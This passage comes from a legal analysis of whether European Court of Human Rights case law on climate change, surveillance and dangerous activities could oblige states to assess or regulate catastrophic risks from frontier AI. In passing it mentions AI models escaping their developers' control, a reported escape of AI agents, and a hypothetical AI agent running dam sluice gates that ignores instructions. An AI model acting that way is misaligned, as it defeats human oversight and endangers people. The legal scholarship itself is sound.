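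The Court accepted that the association, an officially recognised environmental organisation, existed lawfully and worked to protect the environment. But, as Climate Litigation Database's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* reports, the Court doubted that the association's purposes included defending human rights or that it represented affected people, because it had submitted no proper documents about its statutes or members. The judges left the question open, since the application failed on other grounds. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with *Greenpeace Nordic*, in which the Court accepted an association that had no members. It also points out that the Austrian applicants had applied to the Court before the Grand Chamber announced what an association must prove.

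These decisions suggest that the Court will be slow to widen the exception, but they do not show that it regrets making it. In 2024 the Court said that individuals would seldom succeed and that associations should bring climate cases, and it has mostly kept to that position. Some applicants have responded by working with associations. Several of the young Germans have joined a non-profit organisation, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, in a new complaint before Germany's constitutional court, and they cite KlimaSeniorinnen to support the organisation's standing.

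### Judge Eicke's stricter position

Judge Eicke thinks the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights should not have made the exception even for climate change. In his dissenting opinion in KlimaSeniorinnen, he disagrees with the majority about what a human rights court can do about climate change. He does not dispute the danger or the need for urgent action.

Eicke argues that the majority stretched the living-instrument doctrine too far. Part of his argument is that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly asked governments to add a right to a healthy environment to the Convention, and they had not done so. He concludes that governments left the right out deliberately and that the majority had no authority to add it.

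His second charge, that the majority created an *actio popularis*, is hard to rebut. An association can act for non-members, and the majority itself said that climate change may affect everyone in some way, so an association can complain on behalf of practically the whole population. The majority's best answer is that only associations with a suitable purpose and a genuine link to the people affected may do this.

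Third, Eicke doubts that the Court, or the governments that supervise its judgments, could do anything comparable to the expert reviews carried out under the UN climate treaties. A few weeks before the Swiss judgment, a team of experts was due to review Switzerland's latest report, which ran to 297 pages. The team for the previous review had 21 specialists covering six areas. Yet the majority expects the Court to check whether a country's targets are up to date and reflect the best available evidence.

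An AI claim would be even harder to sustain on Eicke's premises. He thought the majority had gone too far even though it could rely on climate treaties and decades of shared science. No treaty body sends specialists to examine how well each European country controls advanced AI, and companies in other countries hold much of the evidence. Eicke also considered the connection between Swiss climate policy and the danger to the women's lives too remote for Article 2, although heatwaves already kill people, so he would presumably think the same of an AI catastrophe that has not happened. His argument about deliberate omission applies less easily to AI, because there seems to be no similar history of governments declining to add protection from AI to the Convention. But an AI claim would still lack the basis in the Convention's text that he insists on.

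Even so, his opinion leaves AI applicants a little room. He was willing to relax the standing rules where no individual could ever satisfy them, which might help an AI association. He accepted the Article 6 violation and would also have accepted, "at a push", a claim about access to courts and information under Article 8. An organisation might therefore complain that national judges refused to hear its case about AI rules the government had failed to enforce, but it could not obtain a ruling that the government must adopt new rules. Eicke has also accepted a claim about uncertain harm, voting in the Italian case to find a violation of Article 2.

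He also predicted trouble with enforcement, because the Committee of Ministers is made up of the same governments on which the Court had just placed new obligations. The Swiss reaction partly confirmed this concern. In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations accusing the Court of judicial activism and stating that Switzerland had no reason to do more in response. That August the government said its climate policy already met the judgment's requirements and criticised the extension of standing to associations. Switzerland nevertheless continued to report to the Committee. In March 2025 the Committee kept the case open and asked for more information, including on how the country quantifies the emissions it may still produce.

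This is a reason for judges to be careful, because the Court depends on governments to carry out its rulings. If a duty based on accepted climate treaties provoked such a response, a duty based on much weaker agreement about AI could provoke a worse one. But it is not a legal reason to confine the judgment to climate change. Governments often dislike losing in Strasbourg, and the Court has kept applying KlimaSeniorinnen since the Swiss parliament objected to it.

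### How firm the limit is

The Italian judgment is weaker authority against an AI claim than it first appears. A Chamber ruling does not bind the Grand Chamber, which could take a different view of a danger with global reach. The Chamber also looked for "other" special considerations before finding none, which it would have had no reason to do if only climate change could qualify. Serghides likewise read the Swiss judgment as limited to its own facts, but not as excluding exceptions elsewhere.

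The facts in Campania also weighed against an exception, because there was a mapped area of contamination and residents could bring their own cases. Neither would be true of a global AI catastrophe. Some AI scenarios are closer than toxic waste to the Chamber's description of climate change. For example, a permanent loss of human control over advanced AI would affect all of humankind and every later generation.

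In practice, though, the limit is fairly firm. A first AI application would go to a single judge, a committee or a Chamber, which could reject it in a few paragraphs by citing the Italian case. The applicants could not ask for a rehearing, because an inadmissibility decision is final. To reach the Grand Chamber, they would have to persuade a Chamber to hand the case over before ruling on it.

Suppose they did, and that the Grand Chamber was willing to apply the three conditions in paragraph 502 of the Swiss judgment outside climate change. Imagine an Austrian association with 3,000 members that complains that Austria has failed to protect people from catastrophic AI risk. It could easily show that it exists lawfully. Its statutes would need more care, since *Fliegenschnee* suggests that they would have to mention defending human rights, not just "AI safety". It should file the statutes and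 details of its membership at the outset.

The third condition is harder to meet. The association could point to a record of serious non-profit work on AI, but it must also represent people who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being. The Swiss women belonged to a group that heatwaves kill disproportionately, whereas members of an AI association would usually be in no more danger than other people. The association might still have standing, because the people it represents do not have to qualify as victims. But the judges would want to know what the threat was, and human extinction is a much vaguer threat than heatstroke. The association would have a better chance with a narrower danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, and evidence of who is exposed to it.

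An AI group would also have to go through the Austrian courts first. Austrian law gives recognised environmental organisations a right to take part in certain proceedings, but their main purpose must be protecting the environment, so the group would not qualify. If it had no other way to be heard in Austria, the Strasbourg judges would have to examine the country's AI policy without any findings from a national court. Eicke and Pavli disagree about the Swiss judgment, but both think the Court should avoid that role.

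## The view that the Court's method carries over to AI

An applicant could accept that the climate rules apply only to climate change and still rely on the reasoning behind them. In paragraph 422 of KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights called for a tailored approach. A lawyer could read this to mean that judges should fit the law to the features of the threat. There is no obvious reason to limit that method to climate change.

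Other parts of the judgment support this reading. The Court explained that climate cases needed special rules on victim status because they concern gaps in general legislation, which affect the whole population rather than a few identifiable people. A complaint about missing AI legislation would fit that description too. Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, thinks the new approach to standing could matter in many other areas where harm is systemic and has complex causes. No one appears to have applied this argument to catastrophic AI risk, so an applicant would have to build it from the judgment and from other fields in which the Court has adapted its tests.

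A later ruling seems to contradict this view. In *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights cited paragraph 422 as the source of a "new and special regime" for climate change, which sounds like a set of rules for one problem. But the Chamber was explaining why Norwegian judges had not been careless when they decided the case under the earlier law, and it had no reason to consider whether another threat might one day deserve its own regime.

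### Secret surveillance

Normally nobody can challenge a law before the Strasbourg court merely because it exists. This rule does not work for secret surveillance, since people whose phones the state taps usually never find out. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the Court therefore let applicants challenge a surveillance law without alleging that anyone had spied on them. Otherwise a state could make Article 8 ineffective just by keeping its surveillance secret.

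Some later decisions required a reasonable likelihood that the security services held information about the applicant, while others treated the law itself as enough. The European Court of Human Rights settled the matter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). An applicant must first show that the law could affect him, either because it targets a group he belongs to or because it covers every user of a service. If national remedies are ineffective, he need not show any personal risk of surveillance. Otherwise, he must show that his own situation puts him at risk. Roman Zakharov, a journalist, qualified because Russian law allowed the interception of any mobile user's calls without notice and gave people who suspected it no effective remedy.

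The Court has also adapted the state's duties. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it considered bulk interception, in which agencies collect huge numbers of communications and search them afterwards. *Surveillance measures* (2025), a summary by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, describes the "end-to-end safeguards" that the Court required. The authorities must assess at every stage whether the measures are necessary and proportionate, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and there must be independent review afterwards. The Court required these safeguards because such systems are open to abuse and there is a legitimate need to keep them secret.

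AI raises a similar problem of secrecy, because outsiders cannot see what a company's unreleased models can do. But a surveillance law restricts everyone's freedom to communicate as soon as it exists, because anyone might be overheard, whereas the absence of an AI law has no comparable immediate effect. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court also refused to treat virtually the whole population as potential victims. The surveillance cases show that the Court will change a test for victim status that defeats its own purpose, but under them an individual worried about AI probably would not count as a victim.

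### Domestic violence

Under the *Osman* test, police must act to protect an identified person from a criminal if they know, or should know, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. The test suits a threat that builds up to a single attack, but domestic violence often comes in cycles, and the attacks may become more frequent and more dangerous.

In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the Grand Chamber adapted the test to domestic violence. A woman had reported her husband's violence, and the police had barred him from the home. He then killed their son. The Court held that authorities must consider how domestic violence develops when they judge whether a risk is "immediate". A risk can be immediate even when nobody can predict the time and place of the next attack. The authorities must also assess the danger to life themselves, by asking questions and collecting information from other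 agencies, because a victim may understate the risk.

The new principles did not help the applicant. The Court repeated that states must not face an impossible or disproportionate burden, and it found no violation by ten votes to seven (Weinberger 2021).

*Kurt* helps an AI applicant by showing that the Court can relax a requirement of immediacy when a danger follows a different course, and that a duty to protect can include a duty to assess the risk. But the Court drew on the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, and on extensive research on domestic violence. Every state it surveyed already carried out risk assessments. It also kept the requirement that the person in danger be identified. These conditions are closer to those that supported the climate judgment than to anything AI applicants now have.

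### How closely AI resembles climate change

If the Court's method depends on the features of a threat, applying it to AI requires comparing AI's features with those of climate change. The worst AI scenarios share the feature of irreversibility. Human extinction could not be undone, nor, by definition, could a permanent loss of control over AI. Lesser mistakes can also be hard to undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall every copy. Other AI harms are easier to reverse, because a company can withdraw a faulty model that runs only on its own servers. An applicant would therefore have to say which danger the government had neglected. The Court also had scientific findings on irreversible climate harm, whereas permanent loss of control to AI is a prediction about something that has never happened.

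The comparison with future generations holds only in part. People not yet born cannot vote on AI policy either, and they would suffer if their parents gave up power that could not be recovered. But the Court was concerned that people alive today would leave others to bear the growing harm from their emissions. If an AI catastrophe came within a decade or two, most of its victims would be alive now, and many of them can vote. Extinction fits even less well, since it would prevent later generations from existing. Europeans also cannot vote in the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models, but the Court has not treated that kind of exclusion as a reason for closer judicial review.

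AI's spread through many sectors resembles climate change only in how widely rules on its use would have to apply, since hospitals, banks, armies and software firms all use it. The most advanced models come from a small number of companies with very large data centres. A regulator could inspect those companies, but not every boiler and car. A gradual loss of control is an exception because, as with emissions, each decision might look harmless but their combined effect would be dangerous.

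The closest match between climate and AI may be the influence of short-term interests. A government that restrains AI gives up growth, military advantage or investment now to avoid a harm that may never come, and it may fear that other countries will go ahead anyway. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that the need to govern AI was widely acknowledged and asked, "where is the action?" His complaint resembles the Court's remarks about climate policy, but he was making a political appeal, while the Court could cite decades of inadequate climate action. Short-term thinking also affects pensions, public debt and flood defences, so if it were enough on its own to justify new rules, the Court could take over much of ordinary politics.

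### The Norwegian oil licences

The duty to assess a danger before authorising it is the part of the climate case-law that would transfer most easily to AI. The Court developed this duty in *Greenpeace Nordic*, which concerned ten licences that Norway's petroleum ministry awarded in 2016 for oil and gas exploration in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, Young Friends of the Earth and six young people, three of them Indigenous Sámi, argued before the Court that Norway should have assessed the climate effects first, including those of burning the oil and gas abroad.

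Norway approves petroleum projects in three stages. It first opens an area of sea, after a broad environmental assessment and public consultation. It then licenses exploration, which formally requires neither an assessment nor a consultation. Finally, a company that wants to extract the petroleum it has found must get a development plan approved, normally after another assessment and consultation. In 2020, Norway's Supreme Court upheld licences granted at the second stage and held that emissions from exported fuel did not have to be assessed until the final stage.

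The Chamber rejected the government's argument that the link between the licences and any harm was hypothetical. Exploration does not always lead to extraction, but in Norway extraction cannot happen without it, and its whole purpose is to find petroleum to extract. The need for further permits did not break this link. It also did not matter that the companies had since given up all ten licences, because a right to information about a risk is preventive and does not depend on whether the harm occurs. The individual applicants failed the victim test, partly because they had no medical evidence of their climate anxiety, but both organisations had standing.

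The Chamber then set out what Article 8 requires. Before authorising an activity that may cause serious climate harm, a state must ensure an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment, in good faith and using the best available science. For petroleum production, this means at least:

- an estimate of the expected greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad;
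- a check by the authorities that the project is compatible with the state's national and international climate obligations;
- informed public consultation while all options are still open and it is still realistic to prevent the pollution at its source.

The assessment behind the 2016 licences did not meet this standard, and the Chamber agreed with the applicants that it was "not fully comprehensive". The Chamber still found unanimously that Norway had not violated Article 8, because the state could correct the omission before any extraction. The Norwegian Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse a plan if climate and environmental considerations required it. Another European court had ruled that national judges must remedy the unlawful consequences of an incomplete assessment. The government had also promised to assess combustion emissions for new plans. The Chamber accepted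 these guarantees even though the ministry had apparently approved several earlier projects without such an assessment, but it warned that widespread waivers could defeat the purpose of the duty.

A campaign group of Norwegian grandparents intervened in the case and told the Court that the final stage was too late to change direction. Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, similarly argue that by then companies have found the fuel and are ready to extract it, so the judgment risks normalising a logic of "fix it later". They also object that the Chamber left out the Grand Chamber's narrower margin for aims and targets.

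### What an assessment of a frontier model would involve

The duty to assess could apply to AI more easily than the duty to cut emissions, because it does not assume that governments have agreed on a safe level of risk. It also draws on older environmental cases, in which the Court often examined how a government reached its decision. But the Chamber also drew support from other international courts, which were dealing with the climate and the environment, so an applicant in an AI case would have to rely mainly on the older cases.

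Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, go through at least two stages that a state could regulate. Developers train a model and later release it to users, often after using it internally for a while. The link between the two resembles the one between exploration and extraction, since a developer normally trains a model in order to use it. By analogy with the Norwegian case, an assessment might have to:

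- test, or before training predict, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out destructive cyberattacks or escape its developer's control;
- cover what users, copies and modified versions might do, including abroad;
- consider the model's effects together with those of similar systems, because a series of separate assessments could miss the total risk;
- give the public enough information to object before the decision, with protection for details that would help an attacker.

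The developer would probably do much of this work, as oil companies do in Norway, so the state would need enough expertise to check it.

The timing of the assessment would be harder to settle. A government could cite *Greenpeace Nordic* and promise an assessment before release. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the public using the model. But unlike oil, which stays in the seabed during an assessment, a model might cause harm before release, as in the escape of AI agents that the California complaint describes. Only an assessment before training or early in it could prevent such harm.

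A more basic difficulty is that Norway had made a decision the applicants could challenge, whereas few states license the training or release of frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a licence. Without a decision to challenge, an applicant would have to argue that the state should create a licensing system, which is a much larger demand than asking it to assess the risks properly before granting a permit.

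One way around this would be to challenge a decision that governments already make, such as a grant for training a particular model or planning permission for a data centre. The grant would be the better target, because its purpose is to produce the model. A data centre might be used to train a frontier model or just to store photographs, so its link to catastrophe is much weaker than the link between exploring for oil and extracting it.

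### Lawyers who derive a duty from human rights

A few lawyers have argued that existing human rights law requires governments to act on AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make the most direct case in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the precautionary principle, a state should not wait for certainty when delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI's potential existential risk.

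If precaution is a legal principle that covers every grave and uncertain danger, an applicant would hardly need the climate judgment, because the duty would follow from that principle. But precaution's legal status is contested. In KlimaSeniorinnen, Switzerland denied that it was an uncontroversial rule of international law, and Austria denied that it was a universal principle of customary law. *Greenpeace Nordic* supports the argument a little, since the Chamber listed precaution among its reasons for requiring an assessment, but that requirement is much narrower than a general duty to regulate any technology that might be catastrophic.

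Vasilka Sancin, an international lawyer at the University of Ljubljana, introduces a body of research on AI and states' duties under the right to life. The research concerns AI in general, so it supports the view that this right can apply to AI more than it supports any conclusion about catastrophe.

Other lawyers doubt that judges should adapt existing treaties to AI through interpretation. Yuval Shany, in a white paper on AI and human rights, warns against relying too heavily on dynamic readings of those treaties and against overloading norms that governments wrote for other purposes. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025), one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, suggests considering whether and how to amend the Convention to protect people in what he calls the machine age. An amendment would have much clearer democratic authority than a new judicial doctrine,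 but it would need the agreement of the governments whose failure to act the applicants would be complaining about.

### Two ways to reach the Court

The usual route begins in a national court. An association might ask its government to introduce safety assessments for frontier models, challenge a refusal in court and apply to Strasbourg if it lost. It would have to raise the substance of every Convention argument in the national courts first. The Norwegian applicants had not done so for their claim that oil policy discriminated against young and Sámi people, and the Chamber rejected that claim without deciding whether it had merit.

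This route is slow. The Norwegian case took about nine years from the licences to the judgment. A complaint about a particular AI model would probably be out of date by the time of a judgment, so it would make more sense to challenge the lack of a procedure than the approval of one product.

The other route is an advisory opinion. Protocol No. 16 to the Convention, in force since 2018, allows the highest courts of participating countries to ask the Court a question of principle about Convention rights, but only if the question arises from a case they are hearing. If a panel of five judges accepts the request, the Grand Chamber gives a non-binding opinion. France and the Netherlands have joined the protocol, but the United Kingdom has not.

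A French association could, for example, challenge its government's refusal to regulate before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. That court could ask whether Article 2 or Article 8 requires a risk assessment before the release of a frontier model. The question would go straight to the Grand Chamber, bypassing a Chamber that might dismiss it by citing the Italian waste case. The association's right to sue would depend on French rules, so it would not have to satisfy Strasbourg's victim test. But the association could only suggest a request, and the Conseil d'État could answer the question itself.

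### Whether the method limits judges at all

Every threat differs from the others in some way. If a difference alone is enough to justify a new test, judges could write special rules for pandemics, antibiotic resistance or financial crises as easily as for AI, and could defend whatever rules they preferred as "fitting the law to the threat".

Stoyanova's criticism of the climate judgment strengthens this objection. She accepts that the special features of climate change shaped the rules on victims, but she finds it unclear how they shaped the state's duties, and she thinks the Court left those duties abstract. If the features of climate change did not determine the state's duties even in the judgment that announced the method, the features of AI are unlikely to determine them either.

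The Court's surveillance and domestic violence cases suggest a partial answer. In each, the Court identified an assumption in the old test that did not hold and explained how the test would therefore leave people unprotected. In *Klass*, the assumption was that people know when the state has interfered with their rights, and in *Kurt*, that a deadly threat builds towards one foreseeable attack. An applicant in an AI case would have to show the same kind of flaw. For the victim test, the faulty assumption might be that some people are always in more danger than others.

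This limit rules out some claims, such as those of the associations in the Italian waste case, which could show no such gap in protection. Adapting a test also does not guarantee that applicants will succeed. Germany, Austria and Norway all won the cases in which the Court adapted or extended its rules against them. But the limit is loose, because the judges themselves decide what counts as a gap and how to fill it.

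The answer also does more to justify hearing a complaint than to establish what the government should have done. This is part of why a duty to assess suits AI. Judges can review whether a government examined a danger before allowing it, and they don't have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

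## The view that AI fits the older law on dangerous activities

Someone who wants governments to regulate AI could rely on the older law on dangerous activities and ignore the climate rules. In the ordinary cases that paragraph 415 of KlimaSeniorinnen describes, the harm has a specific source, judges can tell who is exposed, and the authorities can act at the source. Frontier AI seems to have such sources, because a small number of well-known companies train the most capable models and can stop. On this view, AI is more like a chemical plant than like carbon dioxide, and governments already have a duty to regulate it.

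The argument requires no exception to the ordinary law, so it avoids most of Judge Eicke's objections. But an applicant who relies on that law must also accept its rules about who may complain, and those rules depend on identifying who is exposed.

### What the older law requires

The European Court of Human Rights has no closed list of dangerous activities. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), it said that the duty to protect life applies to any public or private activity that may put life at stake, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Its examples included waste tips, nuclear tests and a fertiliser factory's toxic emissions, and it then added asbestos in a shipyard. Nothing in this reasoning would prevent it from adding the training of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

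Paragraph 538 of KlimaSeniorinnen collects the duties that follow. A state must:

- adopt rules suited to the activity and its level of risk, covering licensing, setting-up, operation, security and supervision;
- make everyone concerned take practical steps to protect people whose lives the activity might endanger;
- enforce those rules effectively and in good time;
- give people access to the essential information they need to assess the risks to their health and lives.

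Under paragraph 539, the authorities must also carry out suitable studies before they decide, though they need not wait for complete data on every point. The state keeps a wide margin of appreciation, and the Court will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it. How much the state must do depends partly on where the threat comes from and how far anyone can reduce it.

### The duties at work

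The clearest failure was at a rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. Slums had grown up around it, with some homes 50 metres from the refuse. In May 1991, court-appointed experts reported that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The prime minister's environment office urged the city council to act, but the council did not fix the problem and later opposed a request to close the tip temporarily. The methane exploded in April 1993, and the refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people.

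In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life because the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" and could have installed a gas-extraction system without excessive cost. Turkey argued that the applicant had chosen to build illegally beside a tip. The Court rejected this argument because the authorities had tolerated the slum for years, taxed its residents and sold them public services.

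The experts had not predicted when the tip would explode. The Court still called the risk immediate, because it existed before the report and could only grow while the tip operated in the same way. This reasoning helps an applicant who can show that AI poses a danger but cannot say when the harm will occur. The analogy is weaker on the remedy, because engineers knew how to vent methane and Turkish regulations already required it, whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to keep a very capable AI system under control.

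*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a technology whose effects were less certain. A company in Baia Mare used sodium cyanide to recover gold from old mining waste, a process new to Romania. Vasile Tătar and his son Paul, who had asthma, lived about 100 metres away. In January 2000 a dam at the site broke. Hungary estimated that the leak killed 1,000 tonnes of fish, according to the Council of Europe's short account of the case, *Tătar v. Romania*.

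The European Court of Human Rights found that the family had not proved that cyanide made Paul's asthma worse. Scientists did not know what dose would have that effect, and one hospital's figures on respiratory disease were not enough to prove the link. But a "serious and substantial" risk to the family's health and well-being was enough to create a duty to protect them, both before the plant opened and after the accident. The Court also cited the precautionary principle. Romania had violated Article 8 because it had not properly assessed the risks or published the study on which it based the permit. Residents who asked about the dangers at public meetings got no answer.

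Precaution had a limited role in this case. Nobody disputed that cyanide is poisonous, and the unpublished study had warned of contamination if the dams collapsed. One of them later did. The uncertainty was about dose and illness. With AI, people also disagree about whether the catastrophic mechanism exists. The Court said it might accept reasoning from probabilities where sufficient and convincing statistics accompanied the scientific uncertainty, but there are no statistics on AI catastrophes.

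*Brincat* is more useful on what a government ought to know. Malta had left workers in a state-owned shipyard exposed to asbestos for decades. It argued that everyone breathes some asbestos and that exposure does not always cause disease. The Court unanimously found violations of the rights to life and to private life, as MaltaToday's *Government left shipyard workers to face asbestos risk since 1970s* reports. The judges decided when Malta should have known of the danger by looking at the scientific research available at the time, a method that Strasbourg Observers calls "very curious". Under the same method, a government could not excuse itself by saying that its officials had not read the published research on AI.

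In all three cases, someone had already been harmed or an accident had already happened. Neither was true in *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), which makes it the best precedent for an AI applicant. Two residents of Milford Haven in Wales feared that a tanker collision at the new liquefied natural gas terminals could cause a huge fire or explosion. The European Court of Human Rights later cited the case as one in which exposure to a serious risk was enough for Article 8 to apply. The residents still lost, because the authorities had regulated the terminals and studied the danger beforehand.

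The strict duties also apply to privately owned hazards, although the hazards in *Öneryıldız*, *Tătar* and *Brincat* all belonged at least partly to the state or a public body. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), people living near a privately owned foundry won under Article 8 at the European Court of Human Rights. The judgment came a year after *KlimaSeniorinnen*, so the older law is still in use for local pollution.

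### Whether AI has an identifiable source

The comparison with a factory works well while a company is training a model, because the company controls the training in a way that nobody controls the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It can stop the training, disconnect the model from the internet or delay the release, and a regulator could order it to do any of these things.

The comparison is weaker once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy that the developer cannot stop. If a downloadable model acquired a dangerous ability, harm could come from thousands of private machines instead of one company.

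How well AI risk fits the older law depends on the scenario. An accident during training has one source, which a regulator can inspect. If someone uses a downloaded model to design a pathogen, the sources are the user, whom nobody may find in time, and the company that published the weights. Publication is a single act by a known company, so a state with authority over that company could require an assessment first. A gradual transfer of decisions to AI has no particular source and fits the older law as badly as climate change does.

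A claim could succeed even if the harm had many sources. In the Italian waste case, the Court applied the right to life to dumping and burning by countless people, most of whom the authorities never identified. But the state had a list of the affected municipalities, so the judges could tell who was exposed. Stoyanova points out that all the differences the Court listed between climate change and ordinary pollution concern causation, the chain from source to victim. With frontier AI, a court could often identify the source but would have much more trouble identifying the victims.

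### Harm that has not happened

Several groups have asked the Strasbourg institutions to act on a technological danger before it caused a disaster. They brought expert evidence, and most of them failed.

In *Tauira v. France* (1995), 19 residents of French Polynesia challenged France's decision to resume underground nuclear tests. They submitted scientific reports as evidence that the tests would increase the risk of radioactive contamination, and they feared that Mururoa atoll might break apart. France submitted its own reports. The European Commission of Human Rights said it could not decide which experts were right. Because scientists disagreed about whether the atoll could fracture, the Commission treated that danger as hypothetical.

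The Commission also set a test that later cases repeated. Applicants must argue in detail that the authorities' inadequate precautions make harm so probable that it amounts to a violation, and the consequences must not be too remote. Pointing to the risks inherent in nuclear energy is not enough, because many human activities create risks. Some of the Polynesians said they were already ill but had no hospital records or other proper medical evidence. Others lived more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site and feared contamination through migrating fish, a risk the Commission considered too remote.

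One of the applicants, Noël Tauira, also complained to the UN Human Rights Committee with two other people from Tahiti (*Communication No. 645/1995*, 1996). The Committee found that complaint inadmissible too, because the three had not shown that the tests put their lives under real threat. An article in Verfassungsblog (2025) suggests that the law on hazardous activities could now help Polynesians, but the article concerns fallout that people have already been exposed to.

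Two Swiss cases concerned nuclear power stations. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near the Mühleberg plant wanted a court to review the extension of its operating licence. They said the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects and fell short of current safety standards. The Grand Chamber held, by twelve votes to eight, that Article 6 gave them no right to a court hearing because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and ...".

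The residents wanted a court to examine their evidence of danger, but the Strasbourg court refused because they had not already proved the danger. In his dissent, Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could use a legal remedy.

In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), residents near the Beznau plant brought an expert report on its defects, but they also lost, by twelve votes to five. The Court thought they were complaining less about a danger to themselves than about a general danger from all nuclear power stations. It said each country should decide through its democratic processes how to regulate nuclear power. A government could make almost the same argument against an applicant who objects to frontier AI in general.

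These two rulings concern access to national courts, so they do not directly decide who counts as a victim before the Strasbourg court. KlimaSeniorinnen also relaxed the imminence requirement under Article 6 for climate cases. An applicant who argues that AI falls under the ordinary law may not be able to rely on that change.

*Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999) concerned victim status. Neighbours of a steelworks argued that its permits did too little to control pollution from melting scrap metal. The European Court of Human Rights held that mentioning the risks inherent in the process was not enough to make them victims, and it found no serious breach of the precautionary principle in the permit conditions. Romania cited this decision in *Tătar*, but the Court found the cases different because the operating conditions in Baia Mare had proved insufficient, and the accident there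 was a large part of the evidence for that.

This suggests that an applicant bringing an AI complaint should say little about the inherent dangers of AI and concentrate on particular precautions that her government has failed to take. For example, the government might have no body that can inspect developers, or it might have ignored a warning from its own experts, as the authorities did in Istanbul. *Hardy and Maile* shows that a court can consider such a complaint before an accident happens, although the applicants in that case lived beside the terminals.

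### A 1% chance of catastrophe

Article 2 requires a "real and imminent" risk to life, which must be sufficiently ascertainable and close to the applicant in both place and time. The European Court of Human Rights has also said that when an activity is dangerous by nature, an applicant may not need to have suffered any particular level of injury.

Suppose everyone accepts a 1% chance that AI will kill the whole population within ten years. The figure is invented to set aside disputes about evidence. If the risk is the same every year, the annual chance is 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%, so each person has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this way in the first year. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of the population, each person's annual risk would be about 1 in 10,000.

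These probabilities are not small by the standards of industrial safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested 1 in 10,000 a year as the most that a member of the public should ordinarily have to tolerate from an industrial hazard. The first figure is ten times that. The Strasbourg Court has no numerical threshold, but it normally asks applicants who complain of a future violation to show that it is likely, and a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening is not. The applicant's best reply is that the violation is her government's present failure to protect her, which is certain if the government has done nothing. *Hardy and Maile* supports her, since the applicants in that case did not have to show that a gas explosion was likely.

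**Proximity.** Timing is a difficulty, though perhaps not a decisive one. On these assumptions the catastrophe is as likely this year as in any later year, and the Court did not require a date in *Öneryıldız*. Physical proximity makes little sense here, because a judge could say that everyone is close to a danger that can reach everywhere, or that nobody is.

The claim most clearly fails on the requirement of personal effect, which the Court uses to separate applicants from the general public. The danger affects the applicant personally in the ordinary sense, because her own life is at risk, but her risk is the same as everyone else's. Raising the probability to 20% would make the danger far more serious without setting her apart.

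The result changes if the danger is to a particular place. Residents of a town below a dam could rely on *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) if the dam's operator let an AI agent control the sluice gates despite engineers' warnings that it sometimes ignores instructions. That case concerned people whose homes flooded after a release of water from a reservoir, and it would hardly matter that the fault here lay in an AI system. The older law can deal with AI that endangers particular people, even if the chance of death is much lower than in the global example.

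Article 8 has a lower threshold, because a serious risk to someone's health or quality of life can be enough even without a threat to life. It still requires a direct and immediate link between the danger and the applicant's home or private life, and general anxiety about AI would probably not establish one.

### A class that includes everyone

The applicant could also try the ordinary law's "class of people" rule, which covers challenges to legislation that has not yet been applied to her. The class can be very broad, but in paragraph 485 of KlimaSeniorinnen the European Court of Human Rights refused to use the rule for a danger that affects virtually anybody.

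An applicant in an AI case can argue that this refusal belongs to the special climate rules, and that a government which insists those rules are confined to climate change should not rely on the parts that suit it. On that argument, neither paragraph 485 nor the especially strict test for individuals in climate cases applies to AI, and the older, more generous rule still does.

This is a fair point about consistency, but it probably would not succeed. The Court refused the class argument because accepting it would have allowed complaints in the general interest, which the Convention forbids in every field. A complaint about a danger to all of humanity raises the same problem. The class cases also usually concern an existing law that affects the people it covers, and an applicant who complains that her country has no AI law cannot point to a text that places her in a class.

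She could define a smaller group, such as people with weak immune systems who would be especially vulnerable to an engineered pathogen. That would answer the objection about numbers, but she would still have to connect the particular danger to this group with something the state had failed to do, using better evidence than the Polynesians had.

The older law would become much more useful after a first serious accident. If an AI-assisted attack killed 40 people, their families would not need to base their case on future harm, and earlier warnings would help to prove that the government knew of the danger. The survivors might also obtain a ruling that prevented something worse, since under *Tătar* the duty to protect people applies with even greater force after an accident. Such a ruling would come too late if no smaller accident preceded the catastrophe.

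## Whether a court could treat AI danger as established fact

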